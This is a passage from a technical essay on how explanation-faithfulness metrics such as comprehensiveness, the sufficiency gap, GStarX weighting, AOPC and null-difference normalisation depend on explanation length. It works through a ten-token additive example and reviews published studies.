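For the sufficiency gap, the matching correction is to divide by n − k, the number of tokens perturbed. This does not remove the advantage of long explanations. The divided gap is the per-token comprehensiveness of the tokens omitted from the explanation, which in an additive model is their mean weight. A correct ranking adds the heaviest omitted token to the explanation at each step, so the mean weight of the remaining omitted tokens either falls or stays the same. Because a lower divided gap is better, a longer explanation scores at least as well as a shorter one.

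| Explanation | Sufficiency gap | Tokens perturbed | Gap per perturbed token |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (token 1) | 0.50 | 9 | 0.056 |
| A (tokens 1 and 2) | 0.30 | 8 | 0.038 |
| B (tokens 1 and 3 to 7) | 0.22 | 4 | 0.055 |
| Tokens 1 to 6 | 0.04 | 4 | 0.010 |

With the division, A now scores better than B, because one of the four tokens that B omits is token 2. But among correctly chosen explanations, the longer one still scores better, and the score is undefined for the whole input, where it becomes zero divided by zero. Longer explanations also score better in the original four-token sigmoid example, even though all the tokens are equally important. The divided gap there falls from 0.08 with one token kept to 0.05 with two and 0.03 with three.

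Dividing by k instead makes the problem worse. A then scores 0.15 and B scores 0.04, so B wins by more than it did before the correction. This happens because B's score was already low and is divided by a large k.

A similar problem arises with measures of retained performance, where higher is better. Ray Choudhury and colleagues also normalised post-hoc accuracy, which is a model's accuracy when it sees only the phrases named in the explanation. Suppose one explanation names two of ten tokens and a longer one names six. The model keeps 80% accuracy with the first, after losing eight tokens, and 90% with the second, after losing four. Dividing by the number of removed tokens gives 10 and 22.5 points per token. The longer explanation's score was 1.125 times the shorter one's before the division and is 2.25 times after it.

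### Weighting by the share of the input

Researchers who explain graph networks have faced the same size effect. *Zorro* (2021) makes the same point as Carton and colleagues about the complete input, but calls comprehensiveness "fidelity". *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes a "characterization score", the harmonic mean of fidelity and 1 minus the sufficiency gap, which lies closer to the lower of the two. Combining the measures does not correct for size, because both improve with length. In the ten-token model, the score is 0.38 for C, 0.58 for A, 0.67 for B and 0.89 for the whole input.

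Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *GStarX*, therefore weighted both measures by explanation size before combining them. In the notation used here, with k of n items selected, their formulas are:

normalised fidelity: F = comprehensiveness × (1 − k/n)

normalised inverse fidelity: I = sufficiency gap × k/n

harmonic fidelity: H = (1 + F)(1 − I) / (2 + F − I)

Higher is better for F and H, and lower is better for I. F and I can each lie between −1 and 1. The last formula rescales them to (1 + F)/2 and (1 − I)/2, so that both run from 0 to 1 with higher values better, and takes their harmonic mean. The results for the ten-token model are:

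| Explanation | k | F | I | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| C (token 1) | 1 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.543 |
| A (tokens 1 and 2) | 2 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.562 |
| Tokens 1 to 3 | 3 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.566 |
| Tokens 1 to 4 | 4 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.568 |
| B (tokens 1 and 3 to 7) | 6 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.509 |
| Whole input | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

The three original explanations now rank A, C, B on both F and H, which seems more sensible than the raw or per-token order. The whole input gets no credit, and a correct ranking scores highest at a moderate length, which is three tokens on F and four on H.

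This happens because adding a token raises F only if it causes an extra fall of more than D(k)/(n − k − 1), whereas the per-token score requires more than D(k)/k. After A's two tokens, F's threshold is 0.50/7, or about 0.07, and token 3 exceeds it with a weight of 0.10. The threshold then rises to 0.10, which is above token 4's weight of 0.08. But the preferred length comes from the choice of weights. The model relies on eight tokens, and nothing in its behaviour gives a reason to stop at the third or fourth.

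The weighting of the sufficiency gap is harder to defend, because the weight is smallest for the explanations that are most likely to be insufficient. An empty explanation has a raw gap of 0.80, the worst in the example, but multiplying it by a selected share of zero gives a perfect 0. Very short explanations benefit in the same way. C's gap shrinks from 0.50 to 0.05, which is better than A's 0.06, although A keeps more of the output.

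The score of 0.500 for an empty explanation is a useful reference point for the published results. Zhang and colleagues compared their method, GStarX, with five others on six datasets. They ran each method at eight explanation sizes, from about 15% to 50% of the graph, and reported its best H on each dataset. GStarX averaged 0.573 and the next best method, SubgraphX, averaged 0.557. Three of the others averaged between 0.484 and 0.495, which is lower than the score for an empty explanation.

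Two of the datasets were text, with words as graph nodes and links from a grammatical parser. On the tweet dataset, four of the six methods scored below 0.500. This doesn't show that their explanations were useless, since an empty explanation gets its score from the weighting. But a difference such as 0.49 against 0.51 is hard to interpret without knowing that, for practical purposes, the bottom of the scale is near the middle.

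Negative values cause another problem because they make the weighting favor longer explanations. The gap is negative when the model is more confident on the selected part than on the full input, and multiplying it by a larger share makes it more negative, which counts as better. Zhang and colleagues give an example of a molecule whose nitro groups, each made of one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms, are known to cause mutations. Their method selected only oxygen atoms and had a gap of −0.234, compared with −0.143 for the full groups. If it selected both oxygens in every group, the full groups contain 1.5 times as many atoms, and weighting cuts the shorter explanation's lead from 64% to 9%. Per-token comprehensiveness has the same problem. If removing the selected tokens raises the model's confidence by 0.10, the score is −0.10 for one token but −0.02 for five, so the longer explanation is penalized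 less.

### The same highlight in a longer text

Per-token comprehensiveness depends only on k, but the GStarX weights also depend on n. Suppose we add 90 tokens of zero weight to the ten-token input. The model relies on the same words as before and the raw scores don't change, but A's normalised fidelity rises from 0.40 to 0.49 because its two tokens are now 2% of the input instead of 20%. Its normalised inverse fidelity also improves, from 0.06 to 0.006.

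The ranking of the explanations can also change. B's normalised fidelity rises from 0.23 to 0.55, which puts it ahead of A. The two score equally at an input length of 31 tokens, and B scores higher on any longer input. When the input is a few hundred tokens long, the correction barely changes the score of a six-word explanation, and longer explanations regain almost all of their original advantage.

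Even within the GStarX experiments, the penalty differed between the two text datasets because the sentences in one averaged 9.2 words and the tweets in the other averaged 21.1. A two-word explanation loses about 22% of its fidelity in a sentence of average length and about 9% in an average tweet, so averages of F or H from the two datasets are not on quite the same scale.

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) includes an older metric that also depends on the length of the text. It is the smallest fraction of tokens, deleted in ranked order, that changes the model's decision. The metric fixes the change in the output and counts the tokens needed to produce it, so adding tokens to an explanation doesn't improve its score. If the decision in the ten-token model changes below 0.50, deleting A's two tokens is enough, for a score of 0.2. B's tokens,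 deleted in the order listed, take three deletions and score 0.3. Lower is better, so A ranks above B. But the 90 extra tokens would reduce these scores to 0.02 and 0.03, and the metric uses only one point on the curve.

### Division by the number of features in toolkits

Software for evaluating explanations sometimes divides the score by the number of "features", which may be words or table columns. This is easy to confuse with a score per changed token, but the divisor is usually n, the size of the whole input, not k, the number of changed tokens.

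*BEExAI* (Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry, 2024) presents a toolkit for models of tabular data that borrows several metrics from text research, with columns in place of tokens. The toolkit removes features one at a time in ranked order and records the model's performance at each step to produce a threshold performance curve. According to BEExAI's *Metrics* page, the toolkit divides the area under this curve by the number of features so that results are comparable across tasks.

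BEExAI's code divides the area under the curve by the total number of features. If performance stayed at 1 throughout, the area would be 9 for a table with ten columns and 99 for a table with a hundred, because the second curve is longer. Dividing gives 0.90 and 0.99. This is a reasonable adjustment for a benchmark whose datasets have between 3 and 359 features. But it divides the scores of all explanations of the same input by the same number, so it can't change which one scores best.

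BEExAI does not divide comprehensiveness or the sufficiency gap by the number of changed features. By default, it selects the top 30% of features for both, so all methods perturb the same number on a given dataset. Its code for comprehensiveness rounds the number of removed features down, so on a dataset with three features it removes none, and every explanation gets a comprehensiveness of exactly zero.

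For text, EvalxNLP's *Evaluation Metrics* page describes a similar area under a curve of accuracy against the percentage of tokens masked, again standardised by the number of features. Lower areas are better for this metric. If the horizontal axis already runs from 0% to 100%, also dividing by the number of features would give longer texts lower areas.

EvalxNLP's complexity measure shows how such a division can go wrong. It divides the entropy of the importance scores by the number of tokens, n, and a lower result is meant to be better. Entropy is high when a method spreads importance evenly over many tokens. A method that spreads importance evenly over 10 tokens has an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30, and a complexity of 0.23. Over 100 tokens, the entropy doubles to 4.61, but the complexity drops to 0.046. The more diffuse explanation scores as five times simpler because entropy grows with the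 logarithm of n, while the divisor grows with n itself. Dividing by ln n would give both explanations a complexity of 1.

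## Can explanations be compared at the same number of tokens?

A tester can make every explanation perturb the same number of tokens instead of adjusting the scores after the test. In a matched-length comparison, the tester chooses a length k and runs the deletion test on the k tokens that each method ranks highest. No method gains by deleting more tokens, because all the scores come from the same point along the deletion curve.

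In an additive model, comparing explanations at the same number of tokens removes the faults of both raw and per-token scores. The comprehensiveness of a set is the sum of its weights, so among all sets of k tokens, the one with the k largest weights has the highest comprehensiveness. The sufficiency gap is the null difference minus that sum, so the same set also has the smallest gap. No method can therefore score better on either measure, for any k, than one that ranks the tokens correctly.

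In the ten-token model, B loses its lead. If its method ranked the tokens in the order listed, its first two are tokens 1 and 3, which score 0.40 against A's 0.50. But a tester could just as well lengthen A to six tokens, and then the outcome depends on how A's method ranked the tokens that A left out. The table gives the comprehensiveness at each length for two possible rankings:

| Ranking | k = 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
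|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's method, if it continues correctly (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| A's method, if it continues badly (1, 2, 7, 8, 9, 10) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| B's method (1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7) | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

If A's method picks poor tokens when its explanation is extended, it leads at two to four tokens and trails at five and six. Both results are correct, and nothing in the model determines which length to use. Cutting every explanation to the length of the shortest isn't a safe default either. If C (token 1 alone) joins the comparison, k falls to 1 and all the methods tie at 0.30, which hides the difference between A and B.

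### One length for a whole dataset

The simplest rule is to use the same number or share for every input, as in the graph experiments with five or ten links and BEExAI's default of 30% of the features. In 2019, DeYoung and colleagues proposed a way to choose the number. They cut each ranking at the average length of the explanations that human annotators had marked in the same dataset. The test is cheap, since it takes only two extra runs of the model per input. (The scores in ERASER's results table come from averages over several percentages of the text instead.)

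The human average depends heavily on the annotators' instructions. Based on DeYoung and colleagues' counts for film reviews, the original annotators marked about 67 tokens per review, while new annotators who had to mark all the evidence marked about 152. For reports of medical trials, the average rose from about 51 to about 176. The proposed cut could therefore double or triple without any change in the model or the methods under test.

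A human average also need not reflect how many tokens the model uses. Suppose only two words in a review affect a classifier's output. At a length of 67, a method that ranks them first and second scores the same as one that ranks them 40th and 60th.

### Equal sparsity in graph studies

Researchers who explain graph networks usually state an explanation's length as sparsity, the share of the input it leaves out, or 1 − k/n. Two explanations of the same input with equal sparsity therefore have equal k. *FlowX* (Gui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) compared comprehensiveness and the sufficiency gap at several fixed sparsity levels. It tested variants of its own method against ten others on nine datasets, including one of sentences converted to graphs and labelled for sentiment.

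Gui and colleagues needed a common unit before they could match explanation sizes. Some of the methods score nodes, others score links, and FlowX scores "flows", the routes information takes from node to node through the network's layers. They converted all the scores to link scores. They acknowledge that this loses information from node-based explanations, and they left out one node-based method partly because they thought the comparison would be unfair. A low score for a converted explanation may therefore reflect the conversion rather than the method. Text researchers face the same difficulty when they turn pairs or spans into lists of tokens.

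The FlowX variant trained to find sufficient explanations did better than most methods on nearly all the datasets, but another method, RC-Explainer, beat it on the sentiment data. Gui and colleagues suggest that one or two keywords are enough for the model to predict the sentiment, while changing the prediction requires removing many words. RC-Explainer builds its explanations up from nothing, so it searches small sets of words almost exhaustively. If they are right, comparing only short explanations would give RC-Explainer an advantage on this kind of text that doesn't carry over to longer explanations. Reporting results at several levels of sparsity at least makes such a pattern visible.

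Exact matching is not always possible. A method that returns whole connected pieces of a graph can't return part of one, so its sparsity may only come close to the target. This matters more when the score changes steeply with the number of tokens. In the ten-token model, going from three correctly ranked tokens to four adds 0.08 to comprehensiveness. That is twice the gap between B's method and the worse version of A's method at three tokens, so a mismatch of one token could reverse the comparison.

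### A target length for each input

Sun and colleagues wanted to compare single tokens, token pairs and pairs of spans, whose top items differ greatly in length. A single number for the whole dataset would not fit, because the spans vary from one input to the next. They therefore set a "dynamic threshold" for each input x, equal to the number of distinct tokens in its top k span pairs:

θ(x, k) = |T_span(x, k)|

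Here T_span(x, k) is the set of tokens in those span pairs. The other two types of explanation must then contain the same number of distinct tokens. If the top three span pairs contain 15 distinct tokens, the token explanation consists of the 15 highest-ranked tokens, and the pair explanation consists of the highest-ranked pairs, added in order until they cover 15 distinct tokens.

They applied this to two tasks that involve comparing texts. In SNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In FEVER, it checks a claim against evidence from Wikipedia. For each task they fine-tuned BERT and BART, which are small models by present standards, and sampled 4,000 test inputs. Their three base techniques were Shapley values, attention weights, and integrated gradients, which add up a model's gradients along a path from a reference input to the real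 one.

Each base technique produced all three types of explanation. Its pairwise version scored every combination of a token in one text with a token in the other. The researchers formed spans by treating these scores as links in a network and running the Louvain algorithm, which finds clusters of closely connected nodes. Neighbouring tokens within a cluster became spans, and each span pair's score was the average of its token pairs' scores. Sharing base techniques makes the comparison cleaner than one between unrelated methods, although poor clustering would hurt only the span pairs.

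Two tasks, two models and three base techniques make 12 cases. The researchers counted how often each type did best:

| Measure | Single tokens | Token pairs | Span pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Sufficiency | 3 | 2 | 7 |

(Sun and colleagues state the counts of 7 and 5 for comprehensiveness and 7 and 3 for sufficiency. The other two numbers are what remains if there were no ties.)

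The clearest result is that span pairs never came first on comprehensiveness. If the three types were equally good and the 12 cases were independent, a given type would have less than a 1% chance of winning none and about a 7% chance of winning seven or more. These odds are only a rough guide because the cases share models and data, but they suggest that the lead of single tokens over token pairs means little and that the seven wins for span pairs on sufficiency are tentative evidence in their favor. On FEVER, span pairs also struggled to beat randomly chosen tokens on sufficiency. The count of seven holds only if the researchers interpreted their sufficiency scores using the formula rather than the figure captions, which contradict it.

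Sun reprints the study in the 2026 thesis with the same scientific content and counts. A later study in the thesis covers only single-token highlights, so Sun's comparison across the three types still uses only BERT and BART.

### Two possible causes of the span results

The threshold matches the final number of tokens, but perhaps not the number along the way. According to the appendix of the paper, the researchers masked one item, then two, and so on up to the target, and averaged the results. With the 15-token target, suppose the top one, two and three span pairs cover 5, 10 and 15 tokens. The average for span pairs is then over three steps, with 10 tokens masked on average. For single tokens, it is over 15 steps, from 1 token to 15, with an average of 8. (The equations in the main text would also permit matching at every step, which would avoid the problem.)

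For sufficiency, the same steps give the model an average of 10 tokens from a span explanation but only 8 from a token explanation. Span pairs therefore have a small length advantage on both measures. They still did worse on comprehensiveness, which makes that result more convincing. But their success on sufficiency may come partly from the extra tokens, an effect the threshold was supposed to remove.

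Sun and colleagues attribute the results to the coherence of the spans. A phrase such as "the most populous county in the USA" includes words that contribute little to the prediction, so masking it has less effect than masking ten carefully chosen tokens. But keeping only the phrase gives the model meaningful text.

Unnatural text could produce the same pattern. Masking fifteen scattered tokens interrupts a text in up to fifteen places, while masking fifteen tokens in a few spans leaves longer stretches intact. The extra interruptions would raise comprehensiveness for single tokens. When only the explanation remains, a few whole phrases look more like ordinary text than isolated words do, which would help span pairs on sufficiency. Both effects could occur even if the tokens were equally important to the model. To separate the two accounts, a test would have to keep both the number and the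 arrangement of tokens constant.

### What equal counts leave out

Cutting or extending an explanation requires a ranking, which an unordered set does not have. If B were just six highlighted words, the tester would have no grounds for keeping tokens 1 and 3. Two tokens drawn at random from B would score 0.19 on average, less than half the score of its two top-ranked tokens. The tester can extend the other explanations to the length of the unordered set, but this works for only one length at a time. Two unordered sets of different sizes, such as the human annotations that Ray Choudhury and colleagues used, can't be matched without dropping or adding tokens arbitrarily.

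Extending a ranked explanation also has a drawback. If a span pair covers ten words, the token explanation has to include ten tokens, even if only three had high scores. A designer would probably never show the other seven to a user. Comparing at ten tokens tests the two rankings fairly, but it doesn't test the three-token explanation that someone would actually read.

Long targets also make the explanations more alike. Any two sets of k tokens from an input of n tokens share at least 2k − n tokens. With a target of 15 tokens and an input of 20, two explanations share at least ten tokens, so any difference in their scores comes from at most five tokens in each explanation. When k = n, the explanations contain the same tokens and get the same score.

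Explanations made of token pairs may not be able to match a target number of tokens exactly, because each new pair adds zero, one or two distinct tokens. If the pairs so far cover 14 tokens and the next adds two, the count skips a target of 15. Sun and colleagues' equations require exact equality, but their appendix refers to the maximum number of items, which suggests stopping at 14. Being one token short hardly matters when the target is 15, though it might when the target is three.

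A dynamic threshold also makes each score depend on the explanation that sets the target. If a researcher switches to a clustering algorithm that finds longer spans, the target rises and the token explanation's score changes, even though the token explanation is the same. Scores from two such studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same targets.

The same number of tokens can carry different amounts of information. "The" and "superb" each count as one token, and a rare name that the model splits into four pieces counts as four. Whether this is a flaw in the comparison depends on its purpose. When the purpose is to test how well a method uses a limited number of tokens, selecting "the", "in" and "the" is a weakness. But those words may be worth including in an explanation that people need to follow, and the comparison still penalises a method for selecting them.

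Finally, the test doesn't account for how an explanation groups its tokens. In Sun's fact-checking example, suppose one explanation pairs "Rodney" in the claim with "Rodney" in the evidence, and "USA" with "California", while another pairs "Rodney" with "California" and "USA" with "Rodney". The second makes much less sense, but both contain the same four tokens, so they get identical scores on every deletion test.

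Sun and colleagues' comparison with human annotations gives an idea of how much this can hide. They used average precision, which is high when a ranking puts the items that humans marked near the top. For BERT on FEVER, the token pairs from Shapley values scored 66.9% on individual tokens and 4.0% on pairs, while random selections scored 65.9% and 10.2%. The Shapley explanations therefore scored about the same as random ones on tokens but much worse on pairs. These scores measure plausibility, not faithfulness, but a deletion test would also fail to detect wrong pairings.

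Another of their tests kept the groups visible by training a second model to predict the first model's outputs from input text in which the explanation was marked and the members of each pair carried the same number. All three types of explanation again marked the same number of tokens, this time the number in the top span pair. For BERT on SNLI with integrated gradients, the second model's F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 100) was 84.7 without explanations, 86.0 with single tokens and 88.9 with span pairs. Span pairs helped most in most of the 12 cases. The grouping may be one reason, but the benefit could also come from marking whole phrases. An explanation that helps to predict a model's output also need not be faithful to how the model produced it.

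### Fixing the effect instead of the length

A tester can also fix the effect and count the tokens needed to produce it, instead of fixing the number of tokens and measuring the effect. The effect is usually a changed prediction, as in the fraction-of-tokens metric from the previous section.

Fixing the length compares the heights of the deletion curves after the same number of deletions, and fixing the effect compares how many deletions the curves take to reach the same height. If the curves cross, the second comparison depends on the chosen height as much as the first depends on the chosen length. In the ten-token model, A's method needs fewer deletions than B's if the decision changes below 0.50. But if it changed only below 0.35, the version of A's method that continues badly would need seven deletions (assuming token 3 comes next in its ranking), and B's would need five.

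*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* tested in 2022 how well such metrics tell real explanations from arbitrary ones. The researchers explained the predictions of BERT and a simpler convolutional network on three text datasets, using methods such as LIME and integrated gradients. They paired each explanation with one that gave every token a random score, for a total of 8,000 pairs per model and dataset. They then counted how often each metric gave the real explanation the better score:

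| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Whether deleting the top token changes the prediction | 8.1% | 10.5% |
| Fraction of tokens needed to change the prediction | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Sufficiency gap | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |

The last two metrics compared the explanations at several matched lengths and averaged the results. The study also included two metrics based on correlations. On BERT, one of these scored 66.9%, slightly worse than the fraction of tokens.

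The figures in the first row are very low because most pairs of explanations tied and a tie did not count as a success, not because the metric usually favoured random explanations. Deleting one token seldom changes a prediction, so in most pairs both explanations failed the test. Explanations can also tie on the fraction of tokens. It has only as many possible values as the text has tokens, and if the prediction never changes, every explanation gets the worst possible score of 1. The researchers point out that this is more likely when the model gives the same prediction for an empty input, as with the harmless Wikipedia comment in Carton and colleagues' study.

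The results by dataset partly fit this account. For BERT, the fraction of tokens favoured the real explanation 72.0% of the time on long film reviews and 65.2% on single sentences from reviews, where the fraction has fewer possible values. But comprehensiveness and the sufficiency gap also did better on the long reviews, so ties can't fully explain the difference.

The two approaches can also disagree about which explanation of a single input is best and which is worst. The study ranked explanations from four methods for the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME came first on the fraction of tokens and last on the sufficiency gap. Word omission, which scores each token by deleting it alone, came last on the fraction and first on the gap.

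The study's test is limited because it assumes that the real explanations are more faithful than random ones, which is probably true on average but not for every input. Word omission also gets its scores from deletions, so metrics that delete tokens may distinguish its explanations from random ones more easily. And a metric that can tell real explanations from random ones may still be unable to separate two good methods. Still, the results are a reason to prefer comparing probabilities at matched lengths over counting deletions until the prediction changes. Counting is also slower, because it can require running the model once for every token, whereas comprehensiveness needed at most five runs.

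A tester could avoid depending on the decision boundary by counting the tokens needed to lower the probability by a fixed amount, such as 0.20. This method still requires a ranking, and it gives no count for inputs whose probability never falls that far.

Gui and colleagues used another fixed target, finding everything in a known correct answer. They built artificial traffic maps in which they knew which routes determined the label, then measured the smallest share of items a method had to select to include all those routes. They reported 1 minus that share, so higher scores are better. They found that explanations made of flows scored higher than those made of links, and took this as evidence that flows are more informative.

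The choice of unit could account for much of that difference. Suppose a network has 19 roads and 200 possible flows, and the three true flows run over six of the roads. A perfect explanation made of roads selects six of 19 and scores 0.68, while a perfect explanation made of flows selects three of 200 and scores 0.985. Counting the distinct roads in each explanation, as Sun and colleagues count distinct tokens, would give both the same score.

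## Does averaging over lengths, or rescaling to the model's limits, remove the effect?

If no single length is the right one, a tester can compare two rankings at many lengths and average the results. Other researchers keep the length and rescale the score, either by dividing it by the null difference or by placing it between the lowest and highest scores possible on the same input. Researchers call all of these operations "normalisation", but they solve different problems. Averaging can change which of two methods scores higher on an input, while rescaling by a constant can't.

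### The average height of the deletion curve

AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, comes from image classification. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, replaced small regions of an image with random pixels, starting with the region that a method ranked highest, and averaged the fall in the model's output over the steps. For a text of n tokens, with D(k) again standing for the fall after k deletions:

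AOPC = (D(1) + D(2) + … + D(n)) / n

(Samek and colleagues also count the starting point, where the fall is zero, and divide by the number of steps plus one. For a given text this lowers every score by the same factor.)

Each D(k) is the sum of the first k steps of the curve, so the step at rank r appears in D(r) and every later term, or n − r + 1 of the n terms. In the ten-token model, the first step counts in full, the second at 90%, and the last at 10%. The steps always add up to the null difference, so a method can raise its AOPC only by putting the large steps earlier. Naming more tokens doesn't raise it, because every ranking contains all of them.

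This settles the choice of k by using every k, but it brings in the part of the ranking that nobody sees. Suppose that the version of A's method that continues badly ranks tokens 3 to 6 last, and that B's method follows its six tokens with 2, 8, 9 and 10. The averages are:

| Ranking | Lengths 1 to 5 | Lengths 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A's method, continuing correctly | 0.562 | 0.675 |
| A's method, continuing badly | 0.480 | 0.587 |
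| B's method | 0.454 | 0.603 |

B's method does worse than both versions of A's over the first five lengths, but better than the bad version over all ten. Most of the improvement comes at seven tokens, when B's method finally deletes token 2. Someone who reads only the top few tokens would prefer either version of A's method to B's.

Like a cut at a fixed length, AOPC needs a ranking, so it can't score an unordered set of highlighted words. A tester could create an order by shuffling the named tokens and deleting them first, then shuffling and deleting the rest. Averaged over many shuffles, the score is 0.61 for A, 0.55 for C, 0.49 for B and 0.44 for the whole input. In an additive model, naming another token raises this score only if the token's weight exceeds the average weight in the input, here 0.08. This penalty for length is sensible, but it comes from the invented order, and averaging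 over shuffles takes many more runs on a real model.

### Which lengths count

DeYoung and colleagues adapted AOPC for text because a single cut had forced them to pick a threshold. Their documents ranged from an average of 16 tokens in one dataset to 4,761 in another, so they used shares of the text instead of counts. They delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results:

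aggregate comprehensiveness = (0 + D(1%) + D(5%) + D(10%) + D(20%) + D(50%)) / 6

The zero is the starting point, with nothing deleted. They define the aggregate for sufficiency in the same way.

Four of the five shares are 20% or less, so the average favours methods that do well when few tokens are deleted. A token ranked in the top 1% appears in all five terms, one ranked between 10% and 20% appears in two, and one in the bottom half appears in none. If the tester rounds fractions of a token up, the five cuts in the ten-token model fall at 1, 1, 1, 2 and 5 tokens. The bad version of A's method then scores 0.323 and B's scores 0.310, the opposite of their order under the full average. The weighting is especially uneven for short texts. In the 16-token dataset, the 1% and 5% cuts are each less than one token, so they either delete nothing or repeat the one-token test.

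The cut-off still varies between studies. Samek and colleagues stopped after 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image, because they were mainly interested in the most important regions. They plotted the score against the number of steps, so readers can see whether the ranking of the methods depends on the cut-off. On one set of photographs, a gradient-based method was clearly better than a random order "at least initially", so the cut-off affected how good it looked.

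*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* applies DeYoung and colleagues' aggregate measures to current language models. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) measures the fall in log-probability, averaged over the top one to five tokens for short contexts and the top 1% to 5% for long ones. In a 1,000-token context, it selects at most 50 tokens, while DeYoung and colleagues select up to 500. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models that read documents, reports curves for the method's order, the reverse order and random orders. Shanklin and colleagues observe that the sizes and their averaging weights are part of the metric's definition. These are the same for every explanation, so no method gets an unfair number of deletions, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give a good top five compared with a good top fifty.

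### Dividing by the null difference

Carton and colleagues were trying to solve another problem. A fall of 0.20 means one thing when deleting the whole text lowers the probability by 0.25 and another when it lowers it by 0.90. They therefore divide by the null difference, N. In the notation used here, their formulas reduce to:

normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / N

normalised sufficiency = 1 − sufficiency gap / N

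Higher scores are better on both measures, and Carton and colleagues clip the scores to between 0 and 1. An empty explanation scores 0 on both, and the whole input scores 1.

Their clearest case is the dataset of Wikipedia comments. Annotators highlighted personal attacks, so they usually had nothing to mark in a harmless comment. On average, they marked less than 5% of the words in harmless comments and about 35% in attacks. Yet the nearly empty explanations looked more sufficient than the longer ones. The comment "makes sense . have a good one ." had a sufficiency of 0.971, on a scale where 1 is perfect, because of the model's default prediction. Dividing by the null difference brings the score of an empty explanation to 0, and the average for harmless comments fell far below the average for attacks.

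The normalised score measures how much of the change from the model's default output the named words account for, and here there was almost no change. The zero is informative, but it doesn't necessarily mean the explanation is poor. If a model answers "no attack" by default, its answer may not depend on any words in the comment, and an empty explanation could be correct.

Normalisation also helps to show where differences between classes come from. In the fact-checking data, comprehensiveness was higher for one label than for the other, and normalisation removed most of this gap. Carton and colleagues conclude that the difference came from the model's bias toward one label. In the film reviews and the reading-comprehension test, a similar difference remained after normalisation, so default predictions can't explain it.

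None of this affects a comparison between a long and a short explanation of the same prediction, because both scores have the same divisor. In the ten-token model the null difference is 0.80:

| Explanation | k | Comprehensiveness | Divided by 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| A | 2 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| B | 6 | 0.58 | 0.725 |
| Whole input | 10 | 0.80 | 1 |

(Normalised sufficiency gives the same four numbers because the model is additive.) B still ranks above A, and the whole input still ranks first. Shanklin and colleagues state the general rule that multiplying a score by a positive constant and adding another constant preserves every ranking of explanations, as long as the constants depend only on the input and the model.

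Averages over a dataset are another matter. Take two methods and two inputs, with invented figures:

| | Null difference | Fall, method P | Fall, method Q | P, normalised | Q, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Input 2 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Average | | 0.24 | 0.295 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Q ranks above P on the raw average but below it on the normalised average, although normalisation does not change which method does better on either input. Inputs with a large null difference have more influence on the raw average, whereas normalisation puts every input on the same scale. A study that reports only the normalised average can therefore rank methods differently for reasons unrelated to explanation length.

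Small divisors also make the scores unstable. With a null difference of 0.03, a change of 0.01 in the model's output moves the normalised score by about 0.33. *Query Circuits* (2025) gives an example from a related field, where researchers look for a small part of a network that reproduces the whole model's answer. Its normalised score compares the model's performance on a question with its performance on a baseline question. In one case the two performances were −0.04 and −0.16, and the small difference between them produced a score of 2.15. In another, where the model did well even on the baseline question, the score was −1.57. Clipping would turn these scores into a perfect 1 and a 0, which look like ordinary results.

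Clipping can also make a shorter explanation tie with a longer one that had a lower raw score. In the earlier three-token model, with weights of 0.40, 0.20 and −0.10, the null difference is 0.50, but deleting only the first two tokens lowers the output by 0.60. The two-token explanation's normalised comprehensiveness is therefore 1.2, which clipping reduces to 1, the same score as the whole input gets.

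### Dropping tokens to look for padding

A padded explanation can still do well after normalisation. To expose padding, Carton and colleagues used the random-dropping test described earlier, and they call its results fidelity curves. They expected these patterns:

| What the explanation is like | Sufficiency as tokens are dropped | Comprehensiveness as tokens are dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Brief, with every token useful | falls fast | falls fast |
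| Redundant | falls slowly | falls fast |
| Padded with irrelevant tokens | falls slowly | falls slowly |
| Made of tokens that work only together | falls fast | falls slowly |

The argument that most dropped tokens won't be missed if many are useless holds only when the tester counts the tokens dropped, but the curves show the *share* dropped. Let A+ be explanation A padded with tokens 9 and 10, which have no weight. Dropping half of A leaves one token, with an average comprehensiveness of 0.25. Dropping half of A+ leaves two of its four tokens, with the same average, because the draw removes useful and useless tokens in equal proportion. In an additive model, the two explanations therefore have identical curves. The curves would differ if they plotted the number of tokens dropped, since dropping a single token lowers comprehensiveness by an average of 0.25 for A and 0.125 for A+.

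Fidelity curves seem better suited to finding redundant or interdependent tokens. The published evidence on padding is limited. Carton and colleagues infer from the fast drop in comprehensiveness that the fact-checking explanations contain irrelevant tokens. But sufficiency also dropped fast, and their own table of expected patterns lists that combination as brevity.

### The best and worst orderings

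The null difference fixes the height at which a deletion curve ends. AOPC also depends on how early the curve rises, which differs between models even when the explanations are perfect. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with two additive models of four tokens. Both output 1 on the full input and 0 on an empty one, and in both cases the explanation ranks the tokens exactly by weight:

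| Weights, heaviest first | Fall after 1, 2, 3 and 4 deletions | AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.75 |
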